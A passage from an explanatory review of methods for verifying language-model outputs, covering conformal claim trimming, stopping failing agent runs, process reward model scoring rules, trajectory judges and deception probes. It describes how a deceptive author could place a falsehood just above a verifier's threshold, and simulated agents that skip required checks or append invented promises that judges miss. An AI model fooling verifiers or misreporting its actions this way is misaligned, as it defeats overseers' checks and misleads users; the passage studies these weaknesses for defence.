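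On competition mathematics problems, the graph method made 90% of trimmed solutions coherent and correct while keeping nearly 80% of the claims. The trimmed solutions were also better starting points for another attempt. GPT models at first made errors on 28% of the problems. That fell to 10% when they completed solutions trimmed with the graph at an error level of 5%, but only to 26% with solutions trimmed without the graph.

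*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the true logical dependencies may be unavailable in practice. A poor graph need not break the guarantee if people label the trimmed solutions directly. But it can make the program delete sound claims or keep unsupported ones in the past solutions, which makes the threshold stricter. GPT-4o, which drew the graphs, struggled with long solutions and produced nonsense for biographies, including circular dependencies between claims. A report like the clinic's contains both kinds of text, a central argument and many separate facts.

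### What retrieval systems lose

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested conformal factuality on systems that search Wikipedia several times before answering. In the later study, Rehman and Yeh let the model decide after each search whether to continue. They took 60 questions from each of three datasets, set the threshold on 30 answers, tested it on the other 30, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

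| Dataset | Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No trimming | 100% | 100% | 81.4% |
| | 90% | 79.6% | 62.3% | 88.8% |
| | 95% | 36.5% | 23.6% | 95.2% |
| Natural Questions | No trimming | 100% | 100% | 65.3% |
| | 90% | 51.4% | 36.0% | 84.5% |
| | 95% | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |
| TriviaQA | No trimming | 100% | 100% | 85.3% |
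| | 90% | 74.4% | 69.7% | 89.4% |
| | 95% | 51.2% | 43.2% | 95.6% |

At the 95% target on Natural Questions, the system deleted every claim in five out of six answers. Even the answers that survived fell short of 95%. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which counts an empty answer as fully supported:

P(supported) = P(empty) + P(not empty) × P(supported, given not empty).

A user who receives a non-empty answer needs to know how likely it is to contain an unsupported claim, and the method does not guarantee that probability. If an error level of 10% leaves 51% of answers non-empty, up to 0.10/0.51 of those, or nearly one in five, may contain an unsupported claim. The clinic needs 90% confidence in the report in front of it, so a 90% guarantee over all reports may not be enough.

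The earlier study, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), contains a more extreme case. GPT-4o-mini met the 95% target on Natural Questions with an overall rate of 96.4%, but only 9.7% of its answers had any claims left, and 28% of those still contained an unsupported one. Across two models and three datasets, between 4% and 31% of claims remained at the 95% target.

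These losses probably overstate what the method would lose with a good verifier. Both studies scored a claim by how closely it resembled a retrieved passage in wording and subject, and a claim can closely resemble a passage that contradicts it. The calibration sets were also small. With 30 answers and a 5% error level, *k* is 30, so the threshold is the highest *V* in the set, and one high-scoring unsupported claim can determine it.

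### Stopping an agent that is likely to fail

Trimming makes less sense for an agent's run, because later steps build on earlier ones and some actions can't be undone. The user instead has to decide whether to let the run continue. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) developed a threshold for this decision that limits how often the system stops a run that would have reached a correct final answer. They call this the false alarm rate, which is a form of false rejection.

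A verifier scores the run after each step. E-valuator combines all the scores so far into a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable those scores are in a run that will fail than in one that will succeed:

*M*ₜ = P(scores up to step *t*, if the run will fail) / P(scores up to step *t*, if it will succeed).

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so the researchers estimate the ratio from past runs. For each step, they train a simple statistical model to predict success from the scores so far, then divide the predicted odds of failure by the overall odds of failure in past runs. If 60% of past runs succeeded and the model now gives this run a 30% chance of success, the ratio is (0.7/0.3) / (0.4/0.6) = 3.5.

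The user checks the ratio after every step, so a successful run has many chances to cross the threshold by accident. E-valuator accounts for this by recording the maximum ratio in each successful past run, since a run crosses the threshold exactly when its maximum does. It then sorts these maxima and chooses a threshold that few successful runs would exceed, much as Mohri and Hashimoto do with their values of *V*.

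They choose a slightly higher position in the sorted list, so that the limit holds with high probability for the particular set of past runs, not just on average. This takes more data. To keep the overall false rejection rate at 10%, they split the 10% into a 9% limit and a 1% chance that the limit fails, which requires at least 49 successful runs.

If the ratio were exact, no such list would be needed. Among runs that will succeed, the ratio would behave like a gambler's money in a fair game, where someone who starts with 1 has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. A threshold of 10 would therefore stop at most 10% of successful runs. With estimated ratios, a version of this shortcut stopped more successful runs than its limit allowed on two of the three datasets in the main comparison.

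Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six datasets of mathematics and general or medical questions. They ran one agent on each dataset, either one of two tool-calling agents or Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. E-valuator stayed within the limit on false rejections throughout. The comparison below is for HotpotQA with a limit of 40%.

| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
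|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw scores | 60% | 84% |
| Raw scores with a threshold set on past runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Without the likelihood ratio, the same calibration caught less than half as many failing runs (second row), so a valid threshold does not by itself ensure good detection. Adjusting the verifier's scores to match observed success rates did not reliably keep false rejections within the limit. The adjusted scores estimate a run's chance of success, which doesn't determine how often a successful run will receive a low score at some step.

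E-valuator also stops failing runs sooner than the other methods. On the mathematics problems, with a limit of 30%, it stopped them after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the others. In another setting on the same problems, it used 84% of the original text output and got 49% of answers right, compared with 57% when every run finished.

The guarantee does not limit how many failing runs are accepted. With a 40% limit on HotpotQA, 22% of failing runs were still accepted. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user can control these missed detections instead by swapping the two hypotheses. The system would then accept a run only after collecting enough evidence of success, with a threshold set on past runs that failed. This suits a user who mainly worries about accepting a bad output, but it requires a representative sample of failures.

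### When the past is a poor guide

Each of these thresholds depends on new outputs resembling the labelled ones. Chen and colleagues set thresholds on claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to claims from smaller open models. The share of fully supported answers fell below the target in several cases, most clearly in mathematics. A clinic that labelled short answers about side effects would face the same problem with its first 40-claim report, or if its supplier updated the model.

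The guarantee is an average over all kinds of prompts. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) warns that this average can hide weaker protection for some groups of prompts. If nine in ten questions concern common drugs and 95% of those answers are sound, the overall rate reaches 90% even when only 45% of answers about rare drugs are sound. Setting a separate threshold for each group fixes this, but each group then needs its own labelled outputs.

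The labels can also be wrong. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues randomly reversed 15% of theirs, the share of false claims in trimmed answers fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%, but the method removed every claim from 77% of answers instead of 25%. This happened because random mistakes make some high-scoring true claims look false, which raises the threshold. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because if the labeller accepts the same plausible falsehoods as the verifier, *V* comes out too low and the threshold lets those falsehoods through. This is a realistic concern because models often supply the labels. In both retrieval studies, the model that wrote the answers also labelled their claims.

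An author who adapts to the verifier breaks the method more directly. If the threshold is 0.86, a deceptive author needs only one useful falsehood that scores 0.87. The author has then chosen where the new report's *V* falls in the ranking, so *V* is no longer equally likely to take any place in it.

The nearest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who had a model replace some true claims with falsehoods it judged it could plausibly have written. The share of fully supported answers fell sharply as more claims were replaced. Adding enough similar falsehoods to the labelled outputs brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty because the verifiers couldn't distinguish these falsehoods from true claims. The falsehoods weren't designed to fool a particular verifier, so an author who designed them to do so could probably do more damage.

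Prinster and colleagues show that a guarantee can still hold after some changes in the model's behaviour. Their method weights each past output by the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. The user must be able to calculate both probabilities, as a developer can when updating a model, and the old model must already be acceptably safe. A user who receives only the finished report cannot calculate these probabilities. They can add deliberately deceptive reports to the labelled set, but the resulting threshold protects only against deception similar to that in the added reports.

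## Combining step scores in mathematical reasoning

Mathematics problems are convenient for comparing combination rules because a solution's final answer can be checked immediately against an answer key. One model writes a solution in steps, a second model scores each step, and a rule combines the step scores into one score for the solution. Most of this research tests how well a rule picks the best of several solutions to the same problem. The clinic must instead accept or reject a single report.

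### A right answer by a wrong step

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give the example of Tyrion, who changes his face mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The problem asks how many masks he uses every two days. A language model answered in two steps:

1. Three outings times two masks makes 6 masks a day.
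2. Since "there are 2 days in a day", 6 times 2 makes 12 masks.

The answer is right, but the second step is nonsense. An outcome reward depends only on the answer, so this solution gets full marks. A process reward scores each step separately, so the first step passes and the second fails. Developers train outcome reward models and process reward models (PRMs) to predict these marks for new solutions.

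Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A model trained only on whether its answers were right gave wrong final answers 23.5% of the time, and a model trained on worked solutions written by people gave them 22.3% of the time. But 19.8% of the first model's right answers contained at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. The step-error figures are rough because they come from 200 solutions per model and the human raters often disagreed.

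The kind of feedback mattered less for the scorers. When each scorer chose among 96 solutions per problem, the outcome-trained one left 14.8% of final answers wrong and the process-trained one left 14.1%. The outcome-trained scorer's verdicts on steps matched human step labels more often (85%) than the answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, because elsewhere bad behaviour can help produce a highly rated result.

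In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and about 800,000 human labels on steps. Given 1,860 solutions per problem, their process-trained scorer chose one with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from newer exams, with 100 solutions each, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained scorer and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

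The two scorers were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on identical ones, with a large process reward model (PRM) supplying the labels, and process feedback still did better than outcome feedback. They attribute the near-tie in the earlier study to its small amount of process feedback. On the easiest problems, their outcome-trained scorer became slightly less accurate as the number of candidates grew, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the scorer ranks first.

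Solutions like Tyrion's are more common on hard problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts mark the first wrong step, if any, in 3,400 solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with the right answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on the competition set MATH, and, on two sets of olympiad-level problems, 32.2% (OlympiadBench) and 51.8% (Omni-MATH). Newer models may make fewer such errors, but for these models a right answer on the hardest problems was weak evidence of sound reasoning.

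### Five rules and two solutions

Suppose solution A has eight steps, each scored 0.85, and solution B has four steps, scored 0.99, 0.99, 0.50 and 0.99. Five common rules rank them as follows.

| Rule | Score for *T* steps | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*_T | 0.27 | 0.49 | B |
| Geometric mean | *T*-th root of the product | 0.850 | 0.835 | A |
| Minimum | lowest score | 0.85 | 0.50 | A |
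| Average | (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*_T) / *T* | 0.850 | 0.868 | B |
| Last step | *s*_T | 0.85 | 0.99 | B |

If each score is the chance that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct, the product of the scores is the chance that the whole solution is correct, even if the steps aren't independent. B is then the better choice, even though one of its steps is no more likely to be right than wrong, because the eight moderate doubts about A lower the product more than the one large doubt about B.

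The geometric mean measures the quality of a typical step, so it depends on where each step begins and ends. If we merge A's eight steps into four pairs, each pair has a 0.72 chance of being correct. The product stays at 0.27, but the geometric mean drops from 0.85 to 0.72, and B now ranks first. This matters in practice because models divide their work inconsistently. Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions had many tiny steps and others a few long ones, so they used a language model to redivide them all before the experts started.

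The argument for the geometric mean is that real scores are inaccurate. Suppose a scorer never gives a sound step more than 0.95. The product is then at most 0.77 for a sound solution of 5 steps and at most 0.36 for one of 20. Lightman and colleagues, who used the product, acknowledge a slight bias against longer solutions. Some penalty for length is reasonable, though, since in ProcessBench the Omni-MATH solutions with errors averaged 8.6 steps and the sound ones 7.4.

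### What a step's score means

The choice of rule depends on what the scorer learned to predict. Lightman and colleagues had people label steps up to the first mistake, so their scores estimate whether each step is correct. Human labels are expensive, so many developers use Monte Carlo estimation instead. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label is based on how many attempts reach the right answer. If four of eight do, the step's estimated chance of success is 0.5.

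This number predicts future success, which can differ from whether the step is correct. A correct first step gets a low score if the problem is so hard that the model usually fails later. The nonsense about two days in a day would probably get a high score, because most attempts to finish the solution would still reach 12.

Multiplying such scores gives the wrong result. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. Three correct early steps each score 0.5, and the final step, which states the right answer, scores 1. The product is 0.125 and the minimum is 0.5, even though the answer is right. Each early score already accounts for any later mistakes, so the product counts the same uncertainty three times. Only the last score takes the whole solution into account. In solution B, a score of 0.50 followed by 0.99 would mean that the solver ran into trouble and recovered.

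Some scorers estimate a third quantity, the chance that every step so far is correct. Uesato and colleagues trained their PRM this way by labelling every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect. An accurate score of this kind can't rise as the solution continues, because later steps don't remove an earlier mistake. The last score is therefore the lowest, so taking the last score or the minimum gives the same result. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also scores whether the solution so far is valid, and uses the last step's score for the whole solution.

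| A step's score is the chance that… | Rule that fits | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| this step is correct, given that earlier ones are | Product, with the minimum as an upper bound | All steps are correct |
| every step so far is correct | Last step or minimum | All steps are correct |
| the solution will reach the right answer from here | Last step | The answer is right |

The average and the geometric mean don't give the probability that a solution is sound under any of these meanings. They can still rank solutions well if the scores are poor estimates of the probabilities in the table.

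### Picking answers and finding mistakes

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, tested whether the source of the labels matters. They trained several PRMs from the same base model. One was trained on 860,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels, another on the same solutions labelled by a language model acting as judge, a third on about 264,000 of the human-labelled samples released by Lightman and colleagues, and a fourth on Math-Shepherd, a public set of Monte Carlo labels.

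Each PRM was evaluated on two tests. In the best-of-eight test, the PRM scored eight solutions to a problem and succeeded if the highest-scoring one had the right answer. On ProcessBench, it had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM finds the first wrong step, and the share of error-free solutions in which it reports no wrong step.

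| Source of labels | Best of eight, average of seven benchmarks | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Qwen's own data | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human labels | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 64.3 | 28.9 |

The first three rows rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Of the three, the PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding mistakes but the worst at choosing answers. The differences in choosing answers are small, however, and taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2, higher than any of these PRMs. The Math-Shepherd model did worst on both tests, so being bad at finding mistakes doesn't make a PRM good at choosing answers.

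Zhang and colleagues explain the reversal by pointing to solutions like Tyrion's, which reach the right answer despite a wrong step. A PRM that correctly gives such a solution a low score may do worse on best of eight, which checks only the answer, than a PRM that misses the wrong step. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the Math-Shepherd model found the mistake 3.8% of the time, and the model trained on human labels found it 38.2% of the time.

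Some process reward models (PRMs) had in effect come to score the answer. In four public PRMs, the final step, which usually states the answer, had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. Using the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution therefore often means scoring the answer and ignoring the reasoning before it.

Zhang and colleagues also compared combination rules and concluded that the last score works best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the product or minimum for those trained on labels from people or a judge. Their detailed results only partly support this. These are the best-of-eight averages for four PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels and one trained on human labels.

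| PRM | Labels | Last step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen model with Math-Shepherd data | Monte Carlo | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen model with human labels | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |

Only one of the four Monte Carlo models does best with the last score, largely because of one benchmark, the science and mathematics questions of MMLU. Without it, the last score is best for three of the four, and the minimum is still best for the model with human labels. But when a larger model writes the solutions, the product has the highest average for all four Monte Carlo models. The argument from what the scores mean is sound, but following it has only a small effect on accuracy, which other differences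 between models can easily hide.

How developers convert Monte Carlo results into labels may blur the distinction between predicting whether a solution will succeed and judging whether it is correct so far. Zhang and colleagues got their best results by labelling a step as wrong only if all eight attempts to continue from it failed. A PRM trained on such labels predicts whether the solution can still be rescued, which is closer to judging correctness.

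They also did well on both tests by keeping only training examples where the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agreed about where the mistake was. A PRM of the same size trained on a larger set filtered this way scored 67.6 on best of eight and 73.5 on ProcessBench. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024 that was simply asked to find the first mistake, scored higher on ProcessBench, at 87.9.

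### Deleting a step

A rule that favours short solutions could reward an author for leaving out a step that the argument needs. If a solution's steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, deleting the step that scored 0.7 raises the product from 0.45 to 0.65, a gain of 43%, and the geometric mean from 0.82 to 0.87, a gain of 5%. Deleting any step with a score below 1 raises the product. The geometric mean rises only if the deleted step scored below it, and the minimum rises only if the deleted step had the single lowest score.

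In practice, the scorer rereads the shortened solution and may lower the scores of the remaining steps because something is missing. Zheng (2026) measured what happens when it does in *StrictPRMBench*, using seven scorers and pools of 32 solutions to each problem from GSM8K and a set of 500 MATH problems. Zheng deleted a necessary step from one solution in each pool but left the final answer intact. The scorer then rated the shortened solution, which replaced another candidate in the pool. Every combination rule used the same pools and scores, so any difference in the selected solution came from the rule.

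The selection changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of scorer and problem set. The difference averaged 9.65 percentage points, and 11 of the 14 differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The largest difference was with a scorer based on InternLM2-1.8B on GSM8K, where the selection changed in 32.6% of pools under the product and 5.9% under the geometric mean. With a Qwen PRM on the same problems, the figures were 4.0% and 3.2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The selection also changed more often under the product than under the minimum or the last score.

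Some selections could have changed because the edited solution replaced the previous winner. Zheng therefore repeated the analysis without those cases, which left 96% of the data and an average difference of 0.0986. In every remaining case where the selection changed, the new winner was the solution with the missing step.

The choice of rule barely changed answer accuracy. On the unedited pools, the Qwen PRM selected 447 right answers out of 500 on GSM8K with either rule. On MATH it selected 372 with the product and 369 with the geometric mean. Yet the two rules selected different solutions for 121 of the GSM8K problems and 216 of the MATH problems, and checking only the answers would miss most of these differences.

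The study does not establish that the geometric mean is the better rule. On MATH, the product could still be up to two percentage points more accurate, and Zheng made this comparison for only one scorer. A changed selection also doesn't always mean worse reasoning. When people compared solutions from 200 cases that Zheng chose because the rules disagreed after a deletion, most raters favoured the geometric mean's choice in 113 cases and had no preference in 84. In a separate comparison on unedited pools, however, most raters had no preference in 374 of 420 cases. The deletions were also artificial, so the results don't show how often models omit necessary steps on their own, or whether training against a product would teach them to do so.

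### Small and inconsistent differences

In other comparisons of these rules by answer accuracy, none has been consistently best. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, a difference of three problems in 500. Their labellers could mark a step as neutral, for example if it was valid but unhelpful. When the researchers counted neutral steps as wrong instead of right, the minimum scored higher, with 77.8% against 77.4%.

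In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built BiPRM, a process reward model that reads each solution forwards and backwards, so that later steps can reveal a mistake in an earlier one. They tried four rules for combining step scores, with three base models, three solvers and two sets of problems. Averaged over these tests, accuracy was 47.5% with the average score, 47.3% with the minimum, 47.0% with the product and 45.9% with the maximum. They adopted the minimum anyway, on the principle that one error invalidates a proof. They didn't test the last step's score, although it should be the natural choice for a model trained on Monte Carlo labels, as theirs was.

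Scoring a solution by its highest step score lowered accuracy by only about 1.5 points and sometimes gave the best result. This is surprising, because a solution with one excellent step and several absurd ones would score well under that rule. If a rule that ignores every mistake does nearly as well as one designed to catch them, answer accuracy is a poor way to distinguish between rules.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares the last score with the product for solutions from four language models. The averages differ by at most one percentage point, and the last score is marginally better overall. *Grounding the Score* (2026) compares five rules on problems that include images, including one that rewards unbroken runs of correct steps. The geometric mean was best or nearly best throughout. By contrast, the Qwen team's two strongest PRMs did better with the product than with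 the last score, by 1.5 and 0.8 points.

These results are hard to reconcile because the studies used different scorers, solvers and sets of rules. Many researchers choose a rule by convention. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) follows earlier papers in multiplying the scores from PRMs that classify steps as right or wrong, and in taking the minimum score from PRMs that produce other kinds of numbers. Multiplying would make little sense for the second group, whose scores need not be probabilities.

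### Accepting a single solution

Selecting among candidate solutions depends only on how their scores rank. If a scorer halves every candidate's score on a difficult problem, the same solution is still selected, but a user who accepts only scores above 0.8 would now reject it. A rule for combining step scores can therefore be excellent for selection but useless with a fixed cut-off.

Best of eight also always returns a solution, even when none of the eight has the right answer. In the Qwen experiments, this happened on about 25% of problems, averaged over the seven benchmarks. The PRM's result on the test doesn't show whether the chosen solution got a low score in these cases, which is what a user with a single output needs to know.

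Uesato and colleagues came closer to the user's decision about whether to trust an answer. They let their system decline to answer when its chosen solution scored too low. Declining 30% of problems reduced the error rate among the remaining answers from 14.1% to 2.7%. Out of 100 problems, the system would answer 70 and get about 2 wrong. Of the 30 it declined, it would have gotten about 12 wrong and 18 right. The cut-off therefore rejected 87% of the wrong answers and 21% of the right ones. Declining half the problems reduced the error rate to 1.5% but rejected 43% of the right answers.

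That test covers only wrong answers, but ProcessBench offers evidence on wrong steps, because marking every step of a sound solution as correct amounts to accepting it under the weakest-link rule. Its Omni-MATH section has 500 solutions with the right answer, of which 241 are sound and 259 contain a wrong step. If a user accepts a solution only when the PRM marks every step as correct, the results from Zhang and colleagues at Qwen imply the following.

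| PRM | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions accepted, at most | Accepted solutions that are sound, at least | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model with Math-Shepherd data | 229 of 241 | 256 of 259 | 47% | 64.3 |
| Qwen model with human labels | 208 of 241 | 186 of 259 | 53% | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (filtered labels) | 200 of 241 | 114 of 259 | 64% | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (filtered labels) | 190 of 241 | 92 of 259 | 67% | 69.3 |

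The figures for flawed solutions are upper limits because ProcessBench gives a PRM no credit for flagging the wrong step, even though the user would still reject the solution. Before any check, 48% of these solutions were sound. Acceptance by the first PRM may therefore be almost no evidence that a solution is sound, yet its best-of-eight score is within a point of the second PRM's. Even for the strongest PRM in the table, the figures guarantee only that two in three accepted solutions are sound, far from the 90% confidence the clinic wants.

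None of these studies compared the five rules by setting a cut-off for each and counting the sound and flawed solutions that passed. The results could differ from those for selection, because candidates for one problem tend to have similar lengths, whereas a fixed cut-off applies to both short and long solutions. With the scorer that gives every sound step 0.95, a cut-off of 0.5 on the product accepts a sound solution of 13 steps and rejects one of 14. The geometric mean avoids this problem, but a single bad step lowers it less in a long solution. If one step scores 0.1 and the rest score 0.95, the geometric mean is 0.61 for a solution of 5 steps and 0.85 for one of 20.

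## Judging an agent's steps or only its result

An answer key shows whether a mathematical result is right, but an agent's work rarely comes with one. The user usually sees a final reply such as "I have refunded €80 to your card", which is the agent's own account of what it did. Checking the result can mean reading that reply, or looking in the shop's database to see whether the money moved. Checking the steps means going through everything the agent did before replying.

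*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a fault that neither check of the result can detect. A shop requires its agent to confirm that a customer is eligible before refunding an order. One agent does this and refunds the right amount. Another skips this step and refunds the same amount to a customer who happens to be eligible. Both agents send the same reply and record the same refund in the database, but the second might also have refunded an ineligible customer.

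### Six faults and five judges

Mohammadi measured which faults different judges miss in runs of a simulated support desk. A fixed script handled refund requests correctly every time. A program then changed one thing in a correct run and replayed it, so Mohammadi knew which runs were faulty and why. The test set has 100 clean runs and 50 for each of six faults, 400 in total.

Four of the faults leave the final reply exactly as it was:

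- The agent looks up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy.
- It looks up the policy for an invented product code.
- It issues a refund without the eligibility check.
- It refunds an amount that the check did not authorise.

Two faults change the reply:

- The agent stops early and sends a holding message.
- It completes the task but adds an invented promise to the reply.

Five judges then decided whether each run was faulty. One was a program with eight fixed rules, and the other four were language models. Only one of the language models judged from the request and the reply alone.

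| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules | 66.7% | 0% | 60 points |
| 14B model, reply only | 61.3% | 33% | 16 points |
| 14B model, told to check each step | 85.7% | 0% | 83 points |
| Majority of three samples of that step judge | 84.3% | 1% | 81 points |
| 8B model, told to check each step | 99.0% | 100% | −1 point |

The 8B model (8 billion parameters instead of 14 billion) has the highest catch rate in the table, but it is useless because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

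### Comparing each fault with its clean twin

The reply-only judge's weakness is harder to see because it still flagged many runs with the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, from 34% to 76% depending on the fault. Nothing it read contained the fault, so these flags don't show that it detected anything.

Paired discrimination is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their clean originals that it flags. It was zero for all four of these faults, and the judge flagged a faulty run if and only if it also flagged the clean version.

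The judge's apparent catch rate came from the kind of request. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent rightly passed an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer case to a person. A wrong-amount refund can occur only where a refund is due, so the judge seemed good at catching that error. When Mohammadi reran the same prompt on newer software, the range fell to 20–26%, and the paired difference was still zero.

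Subtracting the judge's overall false-alarm rate would have corrected too little. It gives 61.3 − 33, or about 28 points, whereas pairing gives 16, because many of the faults were in requests that the judge tended to flag anyway. The weakest-link rule's high rejection rate for long reports with one lie is similarly misleading, because the rule also rejects most long reports that are entirely true.

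The 14B model that checked each step flagged all 200 faulty runs with an unchanged reply and none of the 100 clean runs. It differed from the reply-only judge in both what it saw and what Mohammadi told it to do, so a further experiment tested the two separately. Telling the judge to check each step didn't help it catch these faults if it saw only the reply. Showing it every step but asking only about the reply gave a paired discrimination of 69 points, compared with 100 when it also had to check each step. When asked only about the reply, the judge that saw every step still caught every improper refund, but it caught only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order twice and never read the policy.

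### Promises that nobody checked

The step judge caught only 18% of the invented promises. It flagged a promise of a voucher in all eight runs that contained it, but flagged the other three invented sentences in only one of 42 runs. One reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no subscription appeared in the run. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with 92% confidence.

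Taking a majority of three samples tripled the time per run, from about 10 to 30 seconds, and produced no measurable gain. In 32 of the 42 runs where the majority missed a promise, none of the three samples had flagged it. Flagging a run when any of the three samples flagged it raised the catch rate on promises to 36%, but doubled the false-alarm rate to 2%.

A natural remedy is to split the reply into claims and compare each with the record of what the agent did. Mohammadi did not test this method, but fact-checkers already use it on reports.

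### When few runs are faulty

Three quarters of the runs in the test were faulty. In ordinary use the share may be far lower, which changes how much a flag means. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is

precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

where *b* is the share of runs that are faulty, *c* the share of faulty runs flagged and *f* the share of clean runs flagged. Suppose 50 runs in 1,000 are faulty. The reply-only judge would flag 31 of them, along with about 314 clean runs, so only 9% of its flags would be correct.

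The step judge would flag 43 faulty runs and, at its observed false-alarm rate, no clean ones, for a precision of 100%. But a judge that raises no false alarms in 100 clean runs could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, the top of the 95% confidence interval. At that rate it would flag 34 of the 950 clean runs, and only 55% of its flags would be correct. Mohammadi would need about 740 clean runs without a false alarm to show, with the same confidence, that nine in ten flags are correct.

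Real faults may also be harder to catch than inserted ones. A language model acted as the agent in 60 further runs. The fixed rules and a check of the outcome found faults in 13, all of them early stops. The step judge caught 6 of the 13 and flagged 4 of the other 47 runs. If those rates held and 5% of runs were faulty, about 22% of its flags would be correct. The sample is too small for a reliable estimate, and the rules could not detect two of the six fault types. Still, the gap between 22% and 100% is a good reason to test a judge on the agent it will monitor.

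### Taking the maximum or the average

A judge can read all of a short run. For longer runs, many detectors score each turn or each token (a word or part of a word) and combine the scores. These detectors are often probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations as it processes the text.

Suppose an agent lies in one of 20 turns, and the lie scores 0.9 while each honest turn scores 0.1. The average is 0.14. An honest run with one turn at 0.6 and the rest at 0.1 averages 0.125, so the two runs look almost the same. Their maximum scores, 0.9 and 0.6, are easier to tell apart. But the maximum of an honest run depends on its single worst turn, and a longer run has more turns that could score high by mistake.

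Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, compared the two rules on probes that detect false answers. They tested three language models on four sets of short questions, and the maximum had the higher AUROC in all twelve combinations. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average gain for each model was 0.015 to 0.021. On long answers, the maximum also had the higher AUROC in all six comparisons, in one case 0.849 against 0.728.

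This is weaker support for taking the highest turn score than it first appears. The probe computes 256 learned features for each token, takes the maximum of each feature across the answer, and only then calculates a score, so the maxima can come from different parts of the answer. Taking the maximum over the model's raw activations instead did worse than averaging in nine of twelve cases.

The probe must also suit the rule used to combine its scores. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tests probes fitted to the last token of a text. Scoring every token with such a probe and taking the maximum was worse than scoring only the last token in all six cases, and lowered AUROC on truthfulness by up to 0.10.

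Either simple rule can fail badly on very long inputs, as Google DeepMind found. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They set the thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes on prompts padded with whole code repositories, many close to a million tokens long.

| How the probe combines token scores | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
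|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Maximum, best-performing version trained this way | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum, version with more components | 0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The average missed nearly every harmful request because the surrounding code diluted the request's effect on the score. The maximum caught them, but a long prompt also gives harmless tokens many more chances to cross a threshold set on short prompts. Averaging over a short window before taking the maximum avoids most errors of both kinds, since one odd token no longer determines the score. The probes differ in other ways, so the combination rule does not explain every difference in the table.

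For an agent, the equivalent would be to average over a few neighbouring turns. This would be better at detecting a deception that the agent keeps up over several turns than one false sentence in the final reply.

### False alarms per turn and per run

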